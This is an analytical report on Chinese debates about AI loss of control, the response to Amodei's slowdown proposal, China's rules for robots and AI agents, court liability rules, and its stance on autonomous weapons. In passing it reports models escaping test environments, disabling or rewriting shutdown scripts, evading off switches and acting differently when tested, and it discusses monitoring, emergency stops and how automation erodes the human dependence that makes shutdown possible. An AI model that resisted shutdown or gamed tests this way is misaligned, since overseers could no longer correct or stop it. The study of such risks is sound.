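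These two concerns are hard to combine in practice. Most evidence that models escape their test environments comes from tests, many of them American or British. Wang did not say which reports were untrue. But if Chinese officials dismiss unwelcome foreign results as smears, and Americans distrust Chinese results, the two sides will struggle to agree that any particular model is dangerous.

Other senior figures stress foreign dominance or misuse. At WAIC in 2025, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and unequal access to AI as major challenges. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

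There is a reasonable case for each of these priorities. Terrorists and hostile hackers already want to do harm and need only better tools, whereas a runaway system would have to develop both the ability and the inclination to resist people. Dependence on foreign technology is also a loss of control in the ordinary sense. A country that runs its hospitals on another country's closed models can't inspect those models or stop the supplier from withdrawing them. Someone with this view could believe superintelligence is possible in the distant future and still spend most of the budget on domestic chips.

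The ranking's weakness is that the dangers overlap. Wang's examples suggest that a model that can find and exploit software flaws for a spy can use the same skill to escape its own test environment.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, summarises the essay's three steps. AI companies would first accept outside safety evaluators, leading companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards, and finally governments with different political systems would coordinate. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* reports at length on a television interview Amodei gave the day after the essay appeared. In it, Amodei explained that the evaluators would work inside the companies and watch them train and run their models. He opposed shutting everything down and warned that a sufficiently powerful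 model might evade an off switch.

In the essay, Amodei also argued that any agreement with China would need strict verification, and that in the near term the slowdown would have to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei wrote that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Chinese critics could therefore point to an openly stated plan to restrain China, which Amodei justified on the grounds that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous.

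### The case against the slowdown

Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) called the proposal a Cold War script the day after the essay appeared. The Global Times, a nationalist Party-run tabloid, followed with an editorial describing a "silent AI Cold War". The editorial used the fear of runaway AI to argue for including China, claiming that excluding it would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026).

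The claim is plausible if exclusion means that developers stop sharing what they learn from failures. If an American laboratory discovered that its agents could rewrite their shutdown script, a Chinese laboratory that never heard about it might discover the same problem only after something had gone wrong. But a chip shortage could delay dangerous models as well as useful ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether the controls slow Chinese developers or only cut them off from safety research.

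Chinese analysts made the fuller case in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, argued that the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. The essay appeared a day after Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale became public, and Zhang thought that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can pay for more tests and audits but newcomers may not survive the cost, so the same rules would slow newcomers more than the leaders.

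Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power worth tens of billions of dollars from several suppliers, and that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Xiang Ligang, a veteran technology commentator, found the proposal itself contradictory because Amodei admitted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts maintained that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

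Liu Dian's objection is the most useful of these because it holds whatever Amodei's motives are. It also applies to the independent audits that Chinese scientists requested in their joint statements. A regulator could respond by paying for the audits or exempting small models. Xiang's objection is also strong, since few governments will join an agreement designed to keep them in second place.

The argument from the companies' conduct is weaker, because a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described this dilemma in a blog post that spread widely in China that week (translated by Irene Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do the job equally well within a year. "I have no choice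 but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu wrote, reasoning that slacking off or sabotaging the work would change nothing because other companies would carry on.

Liu had no sympathy for Anthropic, however, and compared the company's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu proposes giving everyone cheap, open access to the best models. This would prevent a few companies from monopolising them, but it would not help with a model that resists its users, and it would make finding every copy of that model harder.

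Among the critics named here, Liu Shaoshan comes closest to doubting the danger itself. Liu, a former colleague of Amodei, directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen. Liu told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to present AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. In Liu's account, a company whose product might decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", with more political influence, a higher valuation and fewer competitors. This is a good reason to be sceptical of what companies say about their own models, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. A company may profit from a true warning, and scientists who sell nothing have given similar ones. Liu seems to accept this, and also told the newspaper that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

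### Accepting the risk and rejecting the terms

In April 2025, according to MIRI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Seventeen months later, Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. These statements are compatible, because someone can believe both that AI threatens humanity and that a particular American executive is using the threat to benefit his company.

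The commentator She Zongming used a martial-arts novel to explain the distinction in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*. In the story, fighters kill one another over a manual that gives its readers extraordinary powers. A master named Wang Chongyang wins a contest for it, locks it away and forbids his disciples to study it. She Zongming considers the fears about advanced AI well founded and compares the best models to the manual. But Wang could settle the fight only because the others respected his skill and character, he didn't make a living by selling the manual, and every school accepted him as a neutral judge. Anthropic sells access to its models, so Amodei fails at least the second condition. She Zongming's objection is to Amodei setting the pace, and it would be much weaker if a body that both countries trusted did so instead.

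The official position leaves less room for a slowdown, whoever proposes it. Two months before the dispute, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech at WAIC endorsed measures against loss of control but said that safety did not mean putting AI in shackles. It repeated Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, and his objection to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. On this view, a government can require monitoring, warnings and emergency plans without limiting how fast AI develops.

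Zheng's warning is hard to reconcile with the fast and steady horse. If rushing AI into use weakens human oversight, a country will sometimes have to choose between speed and control. Chinese leaders have sometimes acknowledged this. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called "reckless competition among countries" a gray rhino, an obvious danger that people ignore. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin later signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

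Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) on 13 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Dong accepts that the most advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, and agrees with Xi that AI must stay under human control. But Dong objects that the standards for judging American models are written mostly by American institutions. When Anthropic first limited access to Mythos, Dong writes, access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong also argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" describe real risks but have become tools for protecting companies and justifying export controls.

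Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for political trust before cooperating. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites, seismic monitors and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong proposes that before a model is released, outside testers check its most dangerous abilities, including deception, with tests that others can repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of these facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights. For example, a developer might publish a digital fingerprint of the model that passed the tests, so that an inspector could later confirm that the company was still running it.

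This is closer to Amodei's proposal than the September headlines suggest. Both call for outsiders to check developers and reject an agreement that relies on good faith. They differ on who should design the checks and whether China should face chip controls in the meantime. An evaluation team chosen jointly by both countries would address much of Dong's complaint, though both governments would worry about spying.

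Dong acknowledges that a single certificate is not enough, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they notice a test. People would also still argue about where to put the red lines. Open-weight models create another difficulty, since anyone who downloads one can run it without keeping records. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its spring 2026 report, according to the Global Times, so China would find this gap especially hard to close.

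### How typical these voices are

The Global Times chose its experts for articles that had already taken a side, and most of those it quoted attacking the slowdown are policy analysts or commentators rather than people who build or test models. MIRI, by contrast, set out to collect statements that show Chinese interest in cooperation. Neither selection shows what the average Chinese AI researcher thinks.

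Conference programmes give a rough idea of how much attention loss of control gets. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than 100 smaller forums at WAIC in 2025, up from 15 the year before. In 2025, the conference also devoted one of its top sessions to safety for the first time. Governance covers much more than loss of control, so these counts are an upper limit on interest in the subject.

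Irene Zhang found that comments on Liu Shengyu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, both on the post itself and on two sites popular with Chinese technologists. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major AI risks as alarmism. Zhang concludes that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to see them as driven only by hostility to China. Zhang may be right, which would be bad for scientific cooperation, but people who comment on a viral post are unlikely to be typical of the engineers who read it. A good survey would ask separately whether AI might escape control and whether China should slow down, because Xiao and She show that the answers can differ.

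### Where machines enter the argument

When these writers connect AI to the physical world, they are mostly thinking of infrastructure. Chen worries that people using American models will attack the networks China depends on. Wang Lihong describes agents that attack "real production systems" on their own, but in computing that phrase means systems in live use, not factories. Liu Shaoshan works on embodied AI, but Liu's remarks in the Global Times are about valuations and geopolitics.

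Zeng's warning most clearly involves the physical world. In the 2024 interview, Zeng mentioned the widespread belief that a superintelligence would compete with humans for resources. Data centres already use a great deal of electricity, land and water, and version 2.0 of the Framework treats this as a planning problem for people to solve. An AI system would need autonomous physical capability to compete for those resources without human help. Zheng's self-improving AI would also need this capability to make the chips that run its improved training programs.

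Dong's records could in principle cover machines too. If a model controls a robot arm, the arm is one of the model's tools, and a log could list every command sent to it. An inspector could then see that the model had told the arm to replace a failed power supply in a server hall. To find out whether the repair had needed a technician, the inspector would also have to know who was in the room.

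## How China promotes and regulates robots and AI agents

The Chinese government closely tracks how many robots the country has, mainly because it wants more of them. The ministries that warn about AI agents and embodied AI also promote both, sometimes in the same document. Their rules cover accidents, data, compensation and emergency stops, but barely address the number of machines or how much they may do without people.

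### Targets for more machines

In its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, MIIT predicted that they would become a disruptive product like the computer, the smartphone and the electric car. The ministry wanted Chinese companies to produce them in batches by 2025 and to have a secure supply chain by 2027. The 2025 government work report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities, was the first to list embodied AI among the future industries that the state would cultivate, according to CAICT and Tsinghua University's *具身智能发展报告* (2026).

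The Party leadership then named embodied AI as a new source of growth, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. In the same sentence, quoted in Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *具身智能十大观察* (2025), it called for workable business models and rules on market supervision. The Party therefore seems to regard regulation as part of building the industry.

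The State Council's 2025 opinion on the "AI+" initiative calls for uptake of agents and new-generation smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The council counts intelligent robots among these devices, along with cars, phones and household appliances.

MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* extends the policy to factories. The Party office through which the CAC also operates co-wrote it. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say that the appendices are unusually detailed about using large models in industries such as aerospace, new materials and semiconductors, and that the policy stresses agents as well as generative AI. The ministries want higher productivity, but a runaway AI system would still depend on people for chip-making, among other things, and each job that machines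 take over in a chip plant slightly reduces that dependence.

China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 percent of the world total, and had more than two million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Humanoids are still rare by comparison. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers worldwide shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, with Chinese companies in the lead. MERICS attributes China's many robot policies and funds to Xi's belief that technology can solve economic, social and governance problems. It sees the country's strength in industrial robots and electric cars as an advantage.

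The kind of robot matters more than the number of robots. CAICT and Tsinghua divide embodied AI into products that move, such as four-legged robots and drones, and those that handle things, such as robot arms and humanoids. They see both spreading from factories and workshops into aerial, underwater and extreme environments. A robot that replaces a failed drive in a server hall has to both move and handle things, in a room that wasn't laid out for robots.

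Buyers are more hesitant than the planners. A China Youth Daily report, *智能机器人“上岗” 风险该由谁来担* (2026), describes customers who are afraid to use embodied robots, worry about breaking them and could not afford to pay for an accident. An embodied robot can go wrong in more ways than a traditional industrial robot because it moves more flexibly. Insurers have begun to cover robots that work in factories and to share the risks of pilot projects. Buyers' hesitation helps explain why the same offices so often promote robots and write safety rules for them, because a company is more likely to buy a robot it trusts not to injure its staff.

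### Voluntary guidelines and planned standards

Five Shanghai organisations, including the city's law society and its AI industry association, published voluntary governance guidelines for humanoid robots at WAIC in July 2024. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that humanoids protect human dignity and do not threaten human security. Makers should also set up risk warnings and emergency response systems, and train users to operate the machines ethically and lawfully. TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework two months later, and it did not cover robots.

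MIIT followed in 2026 with a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. The system sorts the standards the industry needs and shows which ones committees still have to write, so it does not itself set requirements for robots. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The law firm Han Kun, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), describes the system as a response to questions of physical safety and responsibility that arise when AI moves from screens into the physical world.

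Physical safety is harder to ensure for humanoids than for older robots. A wheeled cart stops when an engineer cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A standard for emergency stops therefore has to specify how the robot gets down safely, as well as how quickly it stops. Such a standard would make an out-of-control robot somewhat easier to stop, provided someone can reach the button.

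Lawyers at Han Kun group the system with other rules from the same few months. Five departments issued the measures on AI services that imitate human companions, and ten issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, which took effect on 2 April 2026. The lawyers see the same concern behind all of these rules, that an AI system with a human manner may manipulate people's feelings and that giving it a body may make this worse. For example, a lonely person may confide more in a robot that holds their hand than in an app. This concern is reasonable and similar to TC260's worry about machines that get too close to people, but it has little to do with the risks of machines that can operate without people.

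China has few binding rules on robots. Hangzhou has had a local regulation on embodied AI robots since May 2025, but its title describes it as a regulation to promote the industry. The most concrete national requirement is in a draft mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, published by MIIT in September 2025, which would require cars to check that the driver is still paying attention. MIIT insists on a human here because the cars are not yet good enough to drive alone. It is also testing cars with no driver, and this kind of requirement disappears as the technology improves.

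### What the agent guidelines ask for

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the planning commission and MIIT issued in May 2026 address the problem of control more directly. According to The Straits Times, they list data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks. The newspaper says developers are required to be able to notice when an agent misbehaves, step in, block it and repair the damage.

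The original wording is weaker. In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, these abilities appear in a paragraph about improving the tools for building agents. The ministries want tools that detect anomalous behaviour and expect them to make it easier to deal with agents that break the rules. They present this as an aim for research and development, without requiring any particular company to have such tools by a certain date or specifying what happens if it doesn't.

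The four abilities still form a sensible sequence. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a hospital starts ordering from an unknown company. Monitoring software detects the unusual payment, a manager intervenes by putting the order on hold, the system blocks further payments, and the hospital recovers by cancelling the contract. Recovery is much harder with robots. Operators can often restore software from a backup, but they can't undo a patient's broken hip. Robot safety therefore depends mostly on the first three steps, which have to happen within a fraction of a second.

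The Straits Times also reports that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. This could mean that a person must approve each important action before it happens, or that a person may overrule the agent afterwards. In a factory, the first reading would require someone to be present whenever the machines do anything important, while the second would let the owner leave them running for months and still hold the final authority. The rule also protects only the user, so a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot has no say in its decisions.

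Much of the document is about making agents more capable. The ministries call for technical breakthroughs in planning, long-term memory and cooperation among groups of agents. They also want standard interfaces between agents and software, services and hardware, and wider use of a Chinese protocol that lets agents identify and communicate with one another. In September TC260 warned that a fault in a shared protocol could spread through a group of robots. Common interfaces can make such a group easier to inspect, but they can also let a fault or an intruder reach more machines.

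The ministries support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare and transport, where robots already work, and in media and public security. The list does not include manufacturing or electricity, the industries an AI system would need to keep itself running without people.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has proposed a mandatory standard for agent applications, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile is leading the drafting, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The draft covers an agent's identity, its permissions, the tools and data it uses, and the records it keeps. It also calls for human intervention in high-risk operations, blocking of anomalies, and emergency shutdown. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have to comply.

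The draft applies to agents on devices such as phones, tablets, computers and wearables, and to agents in the cloud that can operate tools, but it does not list robots among the devices. A fleet of warehouse robots controlled by an agent in a data centre might fall under the cloud provision, while a humanoid running the same software on its own computer might not. The drafters could close this gap by adding a word, but some participants already object that the definition of an agent is unclear and that binding rules have come too early.

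In spring 2026, TC260 set up the working group in charge. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is aware of the larger danger, having proposed yellow lines for advanced models two years earlier. The group's 89 member organisations include foreign companies such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Siemens.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Courts had no common guidance on harm from AI until 7 September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court published an opinion in 24 articles. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such an opinion creates no new law but in practice has considerable authority over how judges apply existing law. In *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a post on the Supreme People's Court Monitor blog, Susan Finder gives a reason for choosing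 an opinion over a formal judicial interpretation: interpretations are meant to last, and courts draft them slowly. Finder also suspects that the court timed the release to fit Xi's visit to the United States, though no official has said so.

Under Article 3 of the court's opinion, someone harmed by AI has to show that a developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges are to consider how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it posed, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation in a young industry. AI itself cannot be liable, so in principle there is always a person or an organisation to sue.

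Machines that can injure people fall under a stricter rule. Under Chinese product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The law professor Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that this rule covers AI products in physical form, such as self-driving cars, because they act directly on people and property. Generative AI mainly produces information and doesn't directly injure anyone.

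Chinese liability law distinguishes between products and services, so it is only roughly true that Chinese courts will judge embodied AI more strictly than software. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the patient normally has to prove that the provider was careless. If a care robot crushes a patient's hand, a defect in the robot is enough to make its manufacturer liable. The patient must still prove the defect, which is hard when the robot's behaviour comes from a neural network. A robot that works as it should creates no liability under either rule.

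Sun writes that judges deciding whether a product was defective should consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. A product's ability to learn complicates liability because China's Product Quality Law has long excused manufacturers who can show that a defect did not exist when the product went on sale. If a robot learns a dangerous behavior over a year in someone's kitchen, its maker could argue that the robot had no defect when it was sold. A court could answer that the ability to learn such behavior was itself the defect.

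Liability also becomes complicated when different companies build a machine's body, supply its AI model and run the service. A judge at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has proposed "layered liability" for robots (Li, 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*). The Supreme People's Court has already addressed shared liability for cars with driver assistance. As Shen Weixing of Tsinghua explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the driver, the manufacturer and the seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares.

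Open-source software gets more lenient treatment. Developers who give away a code module and openly describe its functions and risks may escape liability, according to the court newspaper's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Shen argues that they earn nothing from the module and cannot control how others use it. A robot's manufacturer will therefore probably be liable if it installs a free control program that turns out to be dangerous. This gives the manufacturer a good reason to test the program but reduces the developer's incentive to do so.

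A second article in the court newspaper, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), reports that the judges who approved the opinion also wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Damages do this well for frequent injuries that companies can afford to compensate, but they work badly for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible, and they come too late if nobody can stop the machines.

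### What the rules limit

The table sorts the main measures by what they limit, and notes where they come closest to limiting autonomy.

| Measure | Force | What it mainly limits | Closest it comes to limiting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai humanoid guidelines, 2024 | Voluntary | Accidents and affronts to dignity | Emergency response systems |
| Draft driver-assistance standard, 2025 | Mandatory once final | Accidents | Driver must pay attention |
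| Standards system for humanoids and embodied AI, 2026 | Plan for future standards | Accidents | Nothing specific |
| Measures on ethical review, 2023 and 2026 | Ministry rules | Research that poses ethical risks | Outside review of some highly autonomous systems |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | Improper behaviour by agents | User keeps the final decision |
| Agent application standard | Mandatory once final | Permissions, data and emergency stops | Human intervention in high-risk operations |
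| Agent data standard | Proposed | Data | Human checks in critical settings |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2026 | Guides courts | Liability | Autonomy counts when judges assess fault |

No measure in the table caps the number of robots, the share of a factory's work they may do, or how long they may run without staff, but several make autonomy a reason for extra care. The general rules on ethical review, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to conduct a second review of research on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. This review is the closest thing China has to a checkpoint for autonomous machines. However, the experts judge one project at a time, and many individually acceptable projects could together produce an industry that needs very few people.

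SESEC reports that the proposed standard on agents' handling of data similarly calls for tighter controls where agents deal with critical infrastructure, government bodies or automated high-risk operations, including compulsory double-checking by humans "where necessary". If regulators applied the same idea to physical work, a power station might need two people to approve an agent's order to shut down a turbine. But the standard is about data, and even with people approving orders, the station could still run without technicians to do the work.

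A company could build a server hall in which robots replace the drives, repair the cooling and maintain one another. If the robots had never hurt anyone, the data was secure, the insurance was paid, there was an emergency stop button, and the owner could overrule the controlling agent at any time, the hall could satisfy every measure in the table. It would also count as progress under the "AI+" policy. But it would have removed most of the human labour needed to shut the system down without its cooperation.

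Officials have complained of excess in this field once. On 27 November 2025, Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 companies were making the robots, and over half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li feared that very similar products would flood the market and leave less room for research.

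This was a warning about wasted investment. If fifty companies all develop the same kind of dancing robot, none may have enough money left to develop a hand that can use a screwdriver, and investors will lose heavily when most of the companies fail. The commission proposed clearer rules for entering and leaving the market, fair competition, and more work on core technologies. It also wanted companies to share resources and put robots to practical use sooner. If the policy succeeds, fewer Chinese companies will make humanoids, but the robots will be more capable.

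## China's position on autonomous weapons

China has formally proposed an international ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control and that nobody can stop once they have started. It made the proposal under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a new rule. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014.

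The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. China wants to ban a much narrower class of weapons.

### Five features at once

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", as quoted in CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an analysis from an American think tank. In a position paper for the same meeting, the delegation listed five features of such weapons. Chinese diplomats repeated the list with small changes in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

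- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **No termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can end the operation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

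In 2022 Chinese diplomats proposed prohibiting weapons "with all of the five characteristics". They also wrote that the features of a banned weapon were "not limited to" these five, so a sixth condition could be added.

Many existing weapons have some of these features, but almost none has them all. A landmine comes close, since it is lethal, works without an operator, can't be called off and doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't learn. A homing missile may be impossible to recall, but someone has chosen its target. Armies also have reasons to avoid combining all the features, since a weapon that attacked anything and could not be stopped would endanger the troops who launched it. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on such a weapon would add little.

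Evolution is the hardest feature to find in practice. Engineers usually train a weapon's software before deployment and then leave it fixed, partly so that the deployed version is the one they tested. A weapon that retrained itself during battle might qualify, but an inspector would have to find out what its makers had expected it to learn. The Chinese diplomats recognised part of this problem and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

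Lawfare, an American site on national security law, called China's 2018 description very narrow, with many exclusions. People can't direct or stop a weapon with all five features, so the description resembles the loss of control that TC260 fears. But people can also lose control of a system designed to be stoppable. TC260 cites models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. If a weapon ran such a model, its off switch could work when its makers tested it, and the model could disable it later.

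### A drone swarm that can be recalled

The 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable systems, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". These systems must also comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

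In a hypothetical attack, a commander sends a swarm of fifty drones carrying explosives over a front line with orders to destroy armoured vehicles. The drones share camera data, pick out vehicles, divide them among themselves and dive at them. Nobody approves the individual targets, but the commander can call the swarm back by radio.

The swarm is lethal. A commander who only watches hasn't intervened, so whether the swarm is fully autonomous in the Chinese sense depends on whether the chance to intervene counts as control. The answer makes no difference here, because someone can end the operation with a recall order. The drones also attack only armoured vehicles, and their software doesn't change in flight. The table compares the swarm with a landmine and with a second swarm that has no recall.

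| Feature | Landmine | Swarm with recall | Swarm without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| No termination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Yes | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Within China's proposed ban | No | No | No |

Armed drones that choose their own targets and can't be called back would therefore fall outside the ban, provided they could distinguish military from civilian targets and did not learn during the mission. They would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend them. The diplomats' definitions of the two categories thus leave out a large group of weapons.

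The first swarm could move into that group in the middle of an attack if the enemy jams its radio link, because the commander could then no longer suspend it. The designers could make the drones turn back whenever they lose contact, but then anyone with a jammer could defeat them. Protection against jamming is one of the main military reasons for letting drones finish an attack alone, so the need to resist jamming would often conflict with the need to keep the swarm under the commander's control.

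Even if the recall works, it may be of little use. If the drones find and hit a vehicle within ten seconds, the commander can stop the whole swarm but has no time to check whether the vehicle is an ambulance. No outsider would test the recall either, because under the Chinese proposal each country decides on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

Seven European countries, including France and Germany, also proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. They wanted to outlaw lethal systems operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", as quoted by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A weapon could fall under this ban without being indiscriminate or able to learn. The second swarm is much more likely to be covered, although its owner could argue that the officer who launched it provided a responsible chain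 of command.

The United States has a broader concept of autonomous weapons than China does, but doesn't propose to ban them. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), American officials preferred identifying characteristics to negotiating a definition. Pentagon policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. Both swarms fit that description, and the policy prohibits neither outright, though it requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. An American and a Chinese manufacturer could therefore both build the recallable swarm without contradicting their governments' stated positions.

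### Machines that support the weapon

The diplomats also wrote in the 2022 paper that the main purpose of making weapons autonomous is "to reduce the dependence on human and external resources" in military operations, along with helping weapons adapt and survive. They presented this as an ordinary military benefit. But people could stop an AI system that depends on them by withdrawing their labour, and the diplomats did not discuss the danger of reducing that dependence too far.

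The Chinese proposal excluded autonomy outside the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. Robots that refuelled, repaired and rearmed a swarm of fifty drones would presumably fall outside it, as would a factory that built replacements without workers. The swarm could then keep fighting for months with hardly anyone on the ground, while the proposal would apply only to the drones.

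The boundary is unclear even for drones. The diplomats gave reconnaissance as an example of autonomy that raises no humanitarian concern, but two paragraphs later they listed observation as a link in the killing chain. A scout drone that sends a tank's position to an analyst is easy to exclude, but one that sends it straight to the attacking drones is harder to exclude because it has helped to select the target.

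### Why the ban covered only use

According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which CNAS quotes, the Chinese delegation stressed in 2018 that its ban was "limited to use only". China could therefore develop, build and store the banned weapons but not use them.

The diplomats' arguments in 2022 suggest why China wanted this limit. They said the technologies have both civilian and military uses, and warned that general prohibitions might weaken legitimate defence and the right to use technology peacefully. For example, the software that lets a delivery drone recognise a doorstep is similar to software that lets a weapon recognise a vehicle. A ban on development would have to separate the two, and foreign inspectors might have to visit laboratories and drone factories to enforce it. Although the diplomats did not mention secrecy, a government that keeps its military programmes secret has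 an obvious reason to avoid such inspections.

Banning a weapon's use without banning its development has respectable precedents. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China has suggested as a model, prohibits using and transferring the weapons but not developing them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but countries continued to stockpile it for decades.

The approach is weaker for autonomous weapons than for chemical weapons. Inspectors can count the shells in a chemical stockpile, but the difference between a permitted and a forbidden autonomous weapon may be in its software. An army could train with drones that need human approval for every strike, then remove that requirement on the first day of a war. Its rivals would have to assume that it might, and prepare to do the same.

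In 2022 China asked countries to exercise "self-restraint" in research and development, ensure necessary human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and train the people who develop and use such weapons. None of this would forbid a particular project. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called an earlier Chinese position paper, submitted in December 2021, "gibberish".

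### Abstentions and summits

China has been reluctant to vote for the treaty talks it said it wanted. It abstained in November 2023 when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5. China abstained again in December 2024, when the full Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

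The Assembly's next vote, in December 2025, was 164 to 6. China again abstained, along with six other countries, while the United States and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States had not voted against in 2023 or 2024, although Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it had vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations.

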